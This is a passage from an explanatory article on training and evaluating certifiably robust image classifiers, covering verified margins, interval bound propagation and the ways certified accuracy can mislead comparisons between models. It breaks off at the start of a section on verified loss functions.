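# Training losses for certified robustness: verified margins and what certified accuracy leaves out

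## How a classifier's answer is certified

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and picks one label for it from a fixed list. Neural networks do this well on ordinary inputs, but a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make the same network pick a different label. Certified robustness is the part of machine learning that tries to prove that no change below a stated size alters a network's correct answer on a given input. Each proof covers one input, so researchers describe a whole network by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs for which they found a proof.

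### Logits, perturbation sets and margins

The networks in this field mostly alternate two operations. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then sets negative values to zero, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The last affine layer produces one score for each label, called its logit, and the network's answer is the label with the largest logit.

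A toy network with two inputs and four labels is enough to show all of this. Its hidden units are

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 0.5),

and its logits, for the true label y and the rivals a, b and c, are

z_y = 2·h1 + h2, z_a = 1.5·h1 + h2, z_b = 2·h1 − h2, z_c = h1.

At the input (1, 1), the hidden units are 2 and 0.5, so the logits are 4.5 for y, 3.5 for a, 3.5 for b and 2 for c. The network correctly answers y.

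The margin over a rival j is the true label's logit minus the rival's:

m_j(x) = z_y(x) − z_j(x).

Here the true label's margins are 1 over label a, 1 over label b and 2.5 over label c. A positive margin means that the true label scores higher than the other label, so the classifier's answer is correct when all the margins are positive.

Robustness requires the same thing at every nearby input too. The perturbation set B(x, ε) contains every input x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most the radius ε. For the toy network with ε = 0.1, it is the square in which both coordinates run from 0.9 to 1.1. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, it is a box with 3,072 dimensions. The usual radii there are 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour value.

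The worst-case margin over j is the smallest value that m_j takes anywhere in B(x, ε). An input is robust exactly when its worst-case margin over every rival is positive. If the smallest value of each margin is positive, the true label leads everywhere in the set. Conversely, if the true label leads everywhere, each margin is positive at every point, including the point where it is smallest. Such a point exists because the set contains its boundary and the logits vary continuously. Some papers let a tie pass, but here it counts as a failure. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) takes the minimum over the rivals too, so robustness depends only on the sign of one number.

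### Attacks and proofs

Finding that sign is hard, and there are two ways to approach it. One is an attack, which searches the perturbation set for an input that the network misclassifies. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the set. If the search succeeds, the input is not robust. If it fails, we learn very little, because the set may still contain a misclassified input that the attack missed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which PGD attacks a small network's classification of an image of an eight, at radius 0.1, with 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points. The network still classified the worst input that PGD found as an eight, but exhaustive search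 then found an input in the same set that it classified as a two.

A verifier computes a proven lower bound on the worst-case margin, called the verified margin. If the verified margin over every rival class is positive, the input is certified. If any of these margins is negative, either the input is vulnerable or the bound is too loose, and we can't determine which from the verified margin alone. For example, if the worst-case margin is 0.4 but the verifier can prove only that it is at least −0.3, the input is robust but not certified. The gap of 0.7 is the bound's looseness.

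A classifier can be robust without being certifiable, or the reverse, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool even if there is no practical way to prove it. For a linear classifier, we can calculate the distance to the decision boundary exactly, but if that distance is tiny, the certificate is worth little.

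Much of the looseness in practical verifiers comes from ReLUs. A ReLU has a kink at zero, which makes exact minimisation difficult, so many verifiers replace it with the region between two straight lines. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the upper line as joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of its input range. For a unit whose input may lie anywhere between −1 and 3, those values are 0 and 3, and the line has height 0.75 at an input of zero, where the real unit outputs 0. The verifier therefore has to allow for outputs that the network can't produce, and over many units the error can push a verified margin below zero on a robust input. A unit whose input stays on one side of zero adds no such error, because the ReLU is a straight line there.

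A verifier that stops at this point is incomplete, meaning that its certificates are valid but it may fail to certify robust inputs. A complete verifier decides every case, given enough time. The standard method is branch and bound, which picks a ReLU whose input straddles zero, splits the problem into cases where that input is negative or positive, and computes new bounds for each. The unit is exactly linear within each case, so the bounds usually tighten. As *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes, the procedure ends with a proof if the margin's lower bound is positive on every remaining piece, or with a counterexample if it finds a point with a negative margin.

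A verifier for a network with n ReLUs may face 2^n combinations of cases, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex*. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 has 91 digits. Their solver didn't have to enumerate that many cases, because it could ignore many of the ReLUs. But no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems with no known fast general algorithm. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The proof turns a logical formula into a network in which some allowed input produces a particular output exactly when some assignment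 of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast verifier could therefore also determine quickly whether such formulas can be satisfied. Sälzer and Lange also found that the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, which is consistent with the ReLU cases being the source of the difficulty.

Verifiers have improved greatly in the nine years since Reluplex, but verification can still take a lot of computing time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools run branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, was also used to check six networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. Out of 60,000 checks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 ended without an answer. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos put the time for complete verification on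 CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 at 1,311 hours for the networks from one training method and 1,585 hours for those from another. Much of that time went to a few hard inputs, since cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the totals to 208 and 227 hours. The shorter limit did not change their comparison of the methods.

### From margins to accuracy and loss

Given N test inputs x_1, …, x_N, each with its own true label, the two standard measures are simple counts:

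natural accuracy = (number of i for which every margin at x_i is positive) / N

certified accuracy at radius ε = (number of i for which every verified margin over B(x_i, ε) is positive) / N

The second formula needs no separate condition that the network classify x_i correctly, because x_i belongs to its own perturbation set. But it does depend on the true label, which nobody has for a new input in actual use. As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate then guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a network can be certified to give the same wrong answer across the whole perturbation set.

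Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and on its time limit. Between the two measures lies robust accuracy, the share of inputs that really are robust, whether or not anyone can prove it:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ natural accuracy.

Certified accuracy counts an image as a failure if its check does not finish. One of the six networks in the report by Ladner and colleagues is a wide convolutional network for CIFAR-10, tested at radius 2/255. Its natural accuracy is 85.37% and its certified accuracy is 60.28%, with 14.33% of the checks unfinished. The checks took up to 1,000 seconds per image. The network's robust accuracy is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%.

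Neither count is any use as a training objective. A small change to the weights typically moves no margin across zero, so the count stays where it was and gives no hint of which way to adjust them. Training needs a loss that responds to small changes, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. It starts from softmax, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, defines by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the true label:

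cross-entropy = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k) ), where k runs over all labels.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z_y) turns this into

cross-entropy = log( 1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j) ), where j runs over the rivals only.

The second form shows that cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the margins and falls whenever any margin grows. For the toy network at (1, 1), softmax gives y a probability of about 0.55, and the loss is log(1 + e^−1 + e^−1 + e^−2.5), or about 0.60.

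### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get verified margins is interval bound propagation (IBP). It gives every unit in the network a lower and an upper bound, valid for the whole perturbation set, and computes them one layer at a time. Gowal and colleagues write the rule for an affine layer in terms of the centre μ and the radius r of each interval. If the layer has weights W and constants b, then

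new centre = W·μ + b

new radius = |W|·r,

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because the bound has to cover the worst combination of inputs. To make an output as large as possible, each input with a positive weight goes to the top of its interval and each input with a negative weight to the bottom. Either way the output moves by the size of the weight times the radius. Without the absolute values, movements in opposite directions would cancel and the interval would come out too narrow to be valid.

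ReLU is simpler because it never decreases as its input grows, so we only need to apply it to the two ends of the interval. The interval from l to u becomes the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). For example, [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3]. Before the next affine layer, the centre is again the average of the two ends and the radius is half their difference. The whole pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

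For the toy network at (1, 1) with ε = 0.1, both inputs have centre 1 and radius 0.1. The first hidden unit, before its ReLU, has centre 1 + 1 = 2 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives [1.8, 2.2]. The second has centre 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Its weights are 1 and −1, whose absolute values are both 1, so its radius is 0.2 as well and its interval is [0.3, 0.7]. Both intervals lie above zero and ReLU leaves them as they are. The last layer applies the affine rule once more:

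| Label | Weights on h1 and h2 | Centre | Radius | Logit interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y (true) | 2, 1 | 4.5 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | [3.9, 5.1] |
| a | 1.5, 1 | 3.5 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | [3.0, 4.0] |
| b | 2, −1 | 3.5 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | [2.9, 4.1] |
| c | 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | [1.8, 2.2] |

These intervals are valid, but most are wider than necessary. For y's logit to fall to 3.9, h1 would have to be 1.8 and h2 0.3 at the same input. But h1 reaches 1.8 only at (0.9, 0.9), where h2 is 0.5, and h2 reaches 0.3 only at (0.9, 1.1), where h1 is 2. In terms of the inputs, y's logit is 3·x1 + x2 + 0.5, which ranges only from 4.1 to 4.9 over the square. The ReLUs don't cause the extra width here, since both units stay above zero throughout. IBP bounds each unit separately and doesn't track how the units vary together, so it has to allow for every combination of values in their intervals.

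Certified training uses bounds of this kind in the training loss. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, the largest loss at any input in the perturbation set, but computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification and would have to be done for every example at every step. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes two substitutes. The loss at an input found by an attack is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a verified loss, which is a loss such as cross-entropy computed from verified margins, is an upper bound. IBP is fast enough to run at every step, and because it consists of ordinary network operations, gradient descent can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds as well as to fit the data. IBP bounds are often very loose on a network trained in the ordinary way, but Gowal and colleagues found that training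 on them, with the radius raised gradually from zero, produced networks on which they were fairly tight. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the share of test images without a certificate fell from 78.22%, the best earlier result, to 67.96%.

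## Why certified accuracy can fail to tell models apart

Certified accuracy depends only on whether each input's smallest verified margin is above zero, so two models with very different margins can have the same score.

### What the threshold discards

Suppose a verifier checks two models, A and B, on the same four test inputs at the same radius. These are the smallest verified margins it finds for each input:

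| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 75% |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −3.0 | 75% |

Both models score 75%, but a small shift in their margins would separate them. If every margin fell by 0.15, A would stay at 75% and B would drop to 0%. If every margin rose by 0.15, A would reach 100% and B would stay at 75%. A second training run, a slightly looser verifier or a slightly larger radius could each shift the margins by that much.

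The failures on input 4 differ too. A verified margin of −0.1 could easily come from a slightly loose bound on a robust input, and a better verifier might certify that input. A verified margin of −3.0 could come from a robust input only if the bound were loose by more than 3.

When a margin is very close to zero, even rounding matters, because computers evaluate networks in finite-precision arithmetic. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues describe a special rule in the 2026 verification competition, which puts a counterexample in a separate category if the network's computed outputs break the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. They add that a counterexample very near the boundary may still change category depending on how the software runs the network.

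Certified accuracy at one radius also doesn't measure robustness at other radii, because margins that are equal at the input can shrink at very different rates as the radius grows. In the toy network from the previous section, the true label leads both a and b by 1 at the input (1, 1). The margin over a is 0.5·(x1 + x2), which can fall to 1 − ε within radius ε. The margin over b is 2·(x1 − x2 + 0.5), which can fall to 1 − 4ε, as long as ε is at most 0.25. At radius 0.1 the two worst-case margins are 0.9 and 0.6. At radius 0.25 they are 0.75 and 0, so b can tie with the true label and the input is no longer robust.

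Whole networks can also have the same certified accuracy at one radius and different certified accuracy at another. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, compared two small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. At radius 0.1 both had a certified accuracy of 88%. The first network's score fell to 68% at radius 0.2 and 36% at 0.25, while the second's fell to 82% and 78%.

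Certified accuracy also doesn't show which inputs have certificates. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained one network architecture with six certified-training methods and recorded which CIFAR-10 test images a verifier certified for each network. At radius 8/255, the six scores were between 32.59% and 35.41%. Almost 48% of the 10,000 images had a certificate for at least one network, and the other 5,206 had none. Only 2,268 images had a certificate for all six networks, while 2,526, about a quarter of the test set, had one for some networks but not others.

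The networks still agree far more than they would by chance. If each had failed on random images, all six would have had certificates on only about 18 images. Some images seem to be hard for every method, and Mao and colleagues suggest that training could account for this by presenting examples in order of difficulty. Much of the test set therefore doesn't help to compare models, because all the models get the same result on those images.

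### Floors, ceilings and sampling error

In the extreme case, nearly all inputs fall on the same side of the threshold for every model. This happens with adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs found by attacks and uses no verified bounds, so almost no inputs can be certified. Mao and colleagues trained two such networks for radius 8/255. Under strong attacks, one classified 35.93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the other 42.48%. Their certified accuracies are both reported as roughly zero, which hides this difference of more than six points.

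There is little evidence for that zero. Mao and colleagues tried the first ten images with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and the verifier certified none. If a network's true score were 26%, all ten images in a random sample would fail about one time in twenty. The true scores are probably much lower than that, because networks from adversarial training give a verifier more cases to split. On MNIST at radius 0.1, training on interval bounds left about a third as many ReLUs that switch between zero and positive within the perturbation set as adversarial training did. Still, ten images are too few to establish a score of zero or to compare two networks.

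On MNIST at radius 0.1, the six certified-training methods reached certified accuracies between 98.21% and 98.52%, so only 31 images out of 10,000 separated the best from the worst. Attacks capped the best network's robust accuracy at 98.58%, so even a perfect verifier could have certified at most six more images for that network.

Between these extremes, the size of the test set limits how small a difference we can detect. If the true certified accuracy is p and the test set has N randomly drawn inputs, then

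standard error = √( p·(1 − p) / N ).

For p = 0.6 and N = 10,000, the standard error is 0.0049, or about half a percentage point. A model that scores 60% could well score 59% or 61% on a new test set of the same size.

Comparisons between models are a little more precise than this suggests, because researchers usually test both on the same images. Images certified for both models, or for neither, don't affect the difference between the scores. If b images are certified only for the first model and c only for the second, the difference is (b − c)/N, with a standard error of at most √(b + c)/N. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, 3,339 images were certified for some but not all of the six networks, so b + c is at most 3,339 for any two of them, and the standard error of their difference is at most 0.58 points. The gap of 8.4 points between the best and worst networks is far too large to be sampling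 error, but the gap of 0.2 points between the best two could easily be.

Slow verifiers make this worse because researchers can test fewer inputs. The slower of the two verifiers in Maleki and Adibi's experiments took about five and a half hours per image on a six-core processor. Their main results are all even percentages, as a sample of 50 images would give. With 50 images, an 88% score has a standard error of 4.6 points. The gap between 36% and 78% would still be convincing, but the models tied at 88% could really differ by several points.

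### The verifier and its time limit

A looser verifier lowers the verified margins, and it may lower them much more for one network than for another. Mao and colleagues measured this effect by checking the same six CIFAR-10 networks, trained for radius 2/255, with three verifiers. IBP was the fastest. CROWN-IBP, the next fastest, uses interval bounds inside the network and tighter linear bounds for its outputs. MN-BaB, the slowest, uses branch and bound and had up to 1,000 seconds per image. Two of the networks were trained with methods also called IBP and CROWN-IBP, which use the same bounds as those verifiers. The other four were trained with newer methods that combine interval bounds with attacks.

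| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Still correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

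The ranking under IBP is the reverse of the ranking under MN-BaB, and the last column supports the MN-BaB ranking. The IBP-trained network can be robust on at most 56.10% of the images, because attacks defeat it on the rest, while the MTL-IBP network is provably robust on at least 64.41%. So IBP verification ranked the least robust of the six networks first and gave a near-zero score to the network with the highest proven robustness. Its scores mostly reflect how well each network suits interval bounds, and training on those bounds encourages that fit.

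The same effect appears with other kinds of bound. One of the two MNIST networks in Maleki and Adibi's study was trained with a bound from linear programming, which confines each ReLU between straight lines. The other was trained with a bound from semidefinite programming, a slower technique that also captures some of the relations between units. At radius 0.1, a linear-programming verifier certified 82% of the test inputs for the first network and 42% for the second. A semidefinite verifier certified 88% for both. Neither network was trained with this verifier's bound, though the second was trained with one from the same family. Attacks succeeded on 12% and 10% of the inputs, so their robust accuracies are at most 88% and 90%. Nearly all of the 40-point difference under the linear verifier therefore came from the looseness of that verifier's bound.

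Maleki and Adibi's remedy is to run several verifiers in turn, starting with the fastest and passing on only the inputs that remain uncertified. A proof from any verifier is valid, so the combined score is at least as high as the best single verifier's. On the network trained with linear programming, this kept the score at 88% and took 82% less time than using the semidefinite verifier on every input. Combining verifiers can also raise the score. In one test, the semidefinite solver often failed to converge and certified only 22% of the inputs alone, while the combination certified 36%.

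They call the combined method model-agnostic because its guarantees don't depend on how a network was trained. The score, however, still depends on which verifiers are in the sequence. A sequence of only IBP and CROWN-IBP would certify the MTL-IBP network in the table on at most 23.93% of the images, the sum of its two scores. The IBP-trained network would reach at least 54.57%, so the sequence would still rank the two networks in the wrong order. Adding a strong verifier at the end of the sequence solves the problem.

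The choice of verifier may stop mattering once the verifiers are strong enough. Mao and colleagues ran a second branch-and-bound verifier, OVAL, and compared its results with those of MN-BaB on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The results differed on 15 images at radius 2/255 and on 9 at radius 8/255. However, the two verifiers work on similar principles and may well fail on the same images, so their agreement doesn't show that the images neither could verify are vulnerable.

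Unfinished checks can also keep us from comparing networks. For the wide CIFAR-10 network in the previous section, they left a 14-point range for the robust accuracy, wider than the gap between the best and worst networks in the table above. If two networks both had ranges like that, we couldn't say which was more robust, even with a large gap between their certified accuracies.

The results of the verification competition also shouldn't be read as certified accuracies, because the proposers of each benchmark choose its inputs. For a benchmark built from two small image transformers, for instance, the proposers removed the images on which an attack succeeded and those that a bound that takes little compute could already certify. They kept 100 of the remaining images per network and allowed 100 seconds for each. The share of these images that a tool solves measures how well the tool handles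 difficult cases, and is a poor guide to how robust the networks are on ordinary images.

Kaulen and colleagues found that methods compared the same way on CIFAR-10 with a time limit of 100 seconds per image as with 1,000. Their detailed results support this a little less strongly, because the shorter limit recovered most but not all of the best configurations, and certified accuracy kept rising as the limit grew. On the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset they needed 250 seconds. A short limit therefore seems to be enough for ranking methods under the same conditions, but scores are comparable only between studies with similar limits.

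Certified accuracy also leaves out how long verification takes. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, verifying the MTL-IBP network at radius 2/255 took about 75 hours, compared with 36 for the IBP-trained network. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, and stop raising the time limit to gain a few more certificates. A user who has to check many inputs might prefer a network with slightly lower certified accuracy but much faster verification.

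### Random seeds

Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Changing the seed gives a different network with a different score, even if nothing else changes.

Mao and colleagues trained each method with three seeds. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from 0.09 points for TAPS to 0.68 for IBP. MTL-IBP averaged 64.00%, STAPS 63.96% and SABR 63.62%, with standard deviations between 0.22 and 0.37, so three runs each are not enough to rank these methods. The headline figure for MTL-IBP, 64.41%, comes from a single run and is 0.41 points above the method's average.

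At radius 8/255, the ranking of the methods depends on whether we use a single run or the average of three. In the single runs, MTL-IBP came first with 35.41% and STAPS came fifth with 35.11%. When averaged over three runs, STAPS came first with 35.32%, ahead of MTL-IBP with 35.23%. Plain IBP averaged 34.99%, and the standard deviations of the six methods ranged from 0.18 to 0.62 points. Only CROWN-IBP, at 32.49%, was clearly lower than the rest.

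Selective reporting adds to the problem. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers ran each experiment with three seeds and published only the best result. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of half a point, that adds about 0.4 points, more than the gap between many of these methods. Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed for their main results to avoid this.

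They also say that most of their improvements over the earlier figures exceed three standard deviations. For certified accuracy, exactly half do (15 of 30 combinations of method and setting), and none of those is at radius 8/255. Eight of the 15 belong to IBP and CROWN-IBP, the two oldest methods, and one to MTL-IBP, the newest. Standard deviations from three runs are rough estimates, so the exact count means little, but the pattern suggests that the older methods had the most to gain from being revisited.

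Kaulen and colleagues also retrained their best configurations with three seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. When they averaged the runs, some configurations that had looked optimal were worse than others on both natural and certified accuracy. The search had tried each configuration only once, which favours those that happened to get a lucky run. They treat differences from earlier results as meaningful only above 0.5 points. This is fairly lenient, because if two single runs each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

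### Tuning and the trade-off with natural accuracy

Changing the random seed shifts certified accuracy by a fraction of a point, but changing the training settings, called hyperparameters, can shift it by several points. Hyperparameters include the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the radius used in training and the weight given to each part of the loss. If a team tunes its new method carefully but copies the old method's score from an earlier paper, the difference between the scores partly reflects the extra tuning.

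Mao and colleagues put all six methods in one code library, with the same network architecture, the same verifier and a systematic search over settings. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using averages over a batch of examples. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best newer method's advantage over IBP shrank from 0.52 points in the published figures to 0.15. On CIFAR-10, it shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 at radius 8/255, but only from 10.4 to 8.4 at radius 2/255, so the newer methods are still better at that radius.

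Tuning seems to explain most of IBP's gain on MNIST. With the published settings, Mao and colleagues' new library gave a certified accuracy of 93.18%, close to the published 93.10%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. The code made a large difference in another test, where they trained a smaller network with the same settings in the new library and in an earlier paper's code. IBP scored 92.88% in the new library and 81.81% in the earlier code, while MTL-IBP scored 92.49% and 91.45%. IBP was therefore slightly ahead of MTL-IBP in the new library but almost ten points behind in the earlier code. However, the settings had been tuned in the new library, which probably gave that library an advantage.

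Mao and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the highest certified accuracy, but settings that make a network easier to certify often make it worse on ordinary images. Their tuned version of MTL-IBP gained 1.2 points of certified accuracy at radius 2/255 over the original publication and lost 1.3 points of natural accuracy. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the network is for.

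Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared whole sets of trade-offs. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both natural and certified accuracy and better on one of them. The configurations that no other dominates form the Pareto front. To find it, they used an automated search that uses earlier trials to predict which settings to try next. They ran 300 trials for each method on each benchmark, 100 from each of three seeds. Complete verification of every trial would have taken too much computation, so they used faster, incomplete verifiers during the search. They then verified only the configurations on the resulting front with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

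The table lists natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The middle column gives the figures from Mao and colleagues, and the last column gives results for one configuration per method, taken from the fronts that Kaulen and colleagues found.

| Training method | Earlier papers | Common library, 2025 | Pareto search, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
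| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |

The gap to SABR narrowed most for CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020. Its certified accuracy was 8.9 points behind SABR's in the earlier papers, 6.5 points behind in 2025 and 3.5 in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to gradually shifting from the loss on unperturbed inputs to the verified loss during training, which later work had stopped doing. They also ran CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 without a shortcut that the 2025 comparison used to save computation, so the improvement isn't all due to the search.

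The fronts also show differences that single scores miss. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, SABR generally did better where natural accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. On Tiny ImageNet, one SABR configuration had 42.10% natural and 27.42% certified accuracy, while one MTL-IBP configuration had 39.75% and 30.67%, so neither dominates the other. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and the differences were small. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has largely stalled since IBP-based training began.

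However, the search itself relied on the kind of fast verifier that ranked the six networks so badly above. Kaulen and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, to check how well its scores predicted the final ones. The correlation averaged 0.76 but was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at radius 2/255. They could measure this only for configurations that reached the front, so the figure may not describe the search as a whole. Still, the search may have missed good MTL-IBP configurations because the fast verifier couldn't certify them.

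Nearly all of these figures come from networks whose settings were chosen by looking at results on the test set. This is common in the field, and Kaulen and colleagues did it so that their results would be comparable. A test set used this way no longer shows how a network would do on new data. Picking the best of many trials also overstates accuracy, because the best score is partly luck. If 300 equally good configurations had scores with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score would on average be about 1.4 points too high.

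To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. At radius 2/255, every front found this way was strictly worse than the corresponding front tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost every one was. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Part of the drop may have come from training on only four-fifths of the images, which would probably make a network somewhat worse anyway. But we would expect tuning on the test set to inflate scores, and the problem affects both the old scores and the new ones.

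### Scoring a model at many radii

Reporting certified accuracy at many radii instead of one recovers some of the lost information. An input's certified radius is the largest radius at which the verifier certifies it, or zero if the network misclassifies it. The certified accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose certified radius is at least ε. Plotted against ε, this curve starts near natural accuracy and falls towards zero. If, as the radius grew, models A and B lost margin at the same rate, B's curve would drop sharply just beyond the tested radius, while A's would stay at 75% for longer.

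Such curves can show that the ranking of two models changes with the radius. Mao and colleagues quote CIFAR-10 results for a form of randomized smoothing, a technique that adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote among the network's answers. A larger majority gives a larger certified radius, and the guarantee holds with high probability. With a noise level of 0.12, certified accuracy was 48.79% at radius 2/255 and zero at 8/255. Raising the noise level to 1.5 lowered it to 31.41% at 2/255 but raised it to 14.57% at 8/255.

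Curves take a lot of computation with the verifiers discussed above. Smoothing can estimate an input's certified radius from one set of votes, but branch and bound checks one radius at a time. If checking the test set at one radius takes 75 hours, checking it at ten could take several hundred. Some results can be reused, because a proof at one radius also covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger one.

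Interpreting a certified accuracy curve also requires knowing the radius the network was trained for. The IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained for radius 8/255 has a natural accuracy of 48.51%, and its certified accuracy cannot exceed that at any radius. Their network trained for 2/255 reached a certified accuracy of 55.99% at that radius. The first network must therefore score lower at 2/255, but this reflects its training radius more than the quality of IBP.

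The average certified radius summarises the curve in one number. It is the mean of the certified radii over all test inputs, and it equals the area under the curve. It takes account of how far each input is from losing its certificate, but, like certified accuracy at a single radius, it can be the same for very different models. Suppose one model has a certified radius of 0.1 on each of four inputs, and another has a radius of 0.4 on one input and zero on the other three. Both averages are 0.1, but at radius 0.05 the certified accuracies are 100% and 25%.

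*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025) makes this criticism of a measure that had become common in research on smoothing. A classifier that gives every input the same label shows the problem most clearly. On CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes has the same number of test images, it is right on 10% of them, and no perturbation changes its answer. Its true robust radius on those images is unlimited, so its average could exceed that of any useful classifier. To a lesser degree, a real classifier can also raise its average by increasing the radius on easy inputs while doing worse on hard ones.

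### What the count gets right

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius doesn't reward any of this. The constant classifier scores only 10% at every radius. Once an input is certified, a larger margin doesn't raise the score, so a model can improve only by certifying more inputs. If the radius reflects a real requirement, such as the amount of noise a camera may add, the score is the share of test inputs that provably meet it. It is also a lower bound on robust accuracy over the test set, even when the verifier is weak.

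Another advantage of certified accuracy over the margins themselves is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the weights and constants of a network's last layer by 20 multiplies every margin by 20, including the verified margins that interval arithmetic gives, but doesn't change the network's answers or certificates. After this rescaling, model B would have verified margins of 2, 1, 0.4 and −60, and its first margin would match A's. The earlier comparison of A with B is therefore meaningful only if their logits are on similar scales, and an average of verified margins would be a poor way to rank models in general. Cross-entropy does change under this rescaling. A training loss that uses verified margins depends on their size as well as their sign, so it can distinguish A from B even though certified accuracy can't.

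## Loss functions computed from verified margins

A verifier that checks one input at one radius returns a verified margin for each rival label. If v_j is the verified margin over rival j, the simplest way to get a training loss is to put these numbers into the cross-entropy formula in place of the ordinary margins:

verified cross-entropy = log( 1 + Σ_j exp(−v_j) ), where j runs over the rivals.

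The result is close to zero when every verified margin is large and positive. When the smallest margin is far below zero, the loss is roughly that margin's size. The main alternative is the hinge loss, which uses only the smallest verified margin and a target γ:

verified hinge loss = max( 0, γ − min_j v_j ).

The hinge loss falls linearly as the smallest margin grows, and stays at zero once that margin reaches γ. All the hinge losses below use γ = 1.

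For the toy network at the input (1, 1) with radius 0.1, interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of 3.9 on the true label's logit and upper bounds of 4.0, 4.1 and 2.2 on the logits of a, b and c. Subtracting these upper bounds from 3.9 gives verified margins of −0.1, −0.2 and 1.7. The verified cross-entropy is log(1 + e^0.1 + e^0.2 + e^−1.7), or about 1.26, and the verified hinge loss is 1.2. Without perturbation, the cross-entropy is 0.60 and the hinge loss is zero.

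### Why it is an upper bound

The verified loss is useful because it can't be lower than the worst-case loss, as long as the underlying loss function meets two conditions:

1. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss depends only on the margins.
2. Raising a rival's logit never lowers the loss, so the loss never rises when a margin grows.

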